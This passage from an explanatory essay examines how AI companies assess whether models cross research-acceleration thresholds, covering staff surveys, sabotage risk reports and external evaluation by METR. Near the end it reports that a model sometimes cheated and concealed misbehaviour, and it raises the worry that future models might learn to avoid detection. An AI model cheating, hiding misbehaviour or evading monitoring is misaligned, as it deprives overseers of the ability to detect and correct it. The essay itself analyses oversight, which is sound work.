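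### Insiders' knowledge and insiders' interests

The case for asking a company's own staff is strongest for questions about the pace of its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. It gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later, but those scores do not show whether the models make any laboratory work faster.

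Staff also see a model's work over weeks. Participants in the Opus 4.5 survey consistently found that the model did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal. A short test with a precise specification could easily miss this weakness. Anthropic suspected that building a representative set of research tasks would cost more than measuring the effects on its own staff, and might work less well.

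The main argument against relying on staff is that they have an interest in the answer, because a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product and create work for colleagues. Staff may also share the assumptions of the managers who wrote the threshold. Selecting heavy users, as in the Opus 4.5 survey, brings in the people who know the model best, but they may be unusually enthusiastic about it. Enthusiasm would raise their estimates of its ability while an interest in its release would lower them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

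A company can reduce its dependence on this judgement by applying the safeguards before it is sure they are necessary. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. Each report had to meet the standard that Anthropic's policy set for models above the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the company could comply without deciding borderline cases. Someone still has to judge whether each report's argument is good enough.

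Better surveys would also help. A company could ask for percentages, include people who do not work on the product, follow up on a random selection of answers from both sides, and have an outside body collect the responses so that managers cannot identify who gave them. Structured expert elicitation uses much the same precautions, and they cost little compared with training a frontier model.

### Outside evaluators

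METR has become one of the main outside evaluators of frontier models. According to its overview page, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free use of them. METR did 12 of the 15 model evaluations listed there in partnership with developers. It did the other three, of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement.

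The terms of three reviews in 2026 differed:

| Review | What the company provided | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 risk report | Non-public evidence and answers to questions | Could request redactions or veto publication |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Had to review and approve the post |
| Opus 5.5 | Access to the model for 10 business days | Could review and edit METR's summary |

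METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing from the first review, that OpenAI's review of the second did not lead METR to change any conclusions, and that METR approved the final text of the third. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, so it advises the public not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

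Readers can also overestimate what a review covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, and the system card describes the external test results as consistent with the company's own finding on AI research. But METR (2026) describes its work on Opus 5.5 as preliminary and based on five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. An assessor should therefore not treat the evaluation as independent confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

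A short test before release also cannot answer some questions. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because a company that could catch such conduct would probably also catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, finding out whether training had succeeded or monitoring had failed requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

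A promise made in September 2026 could provide such access. In an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could see the original survey answers and the conversations that followed, instead of a summary. But if the company could choose what the evaluator examined or veto the findings, outsiders would still have to trust the company.

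METR has since kept working on the measurements. It lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, and has published a proposal for how developers could work with METR to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Part of the proposal covers how to analyse automation's effect on a company's progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's evaluations of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so even evaluators with complete access may have to rely on judgement.
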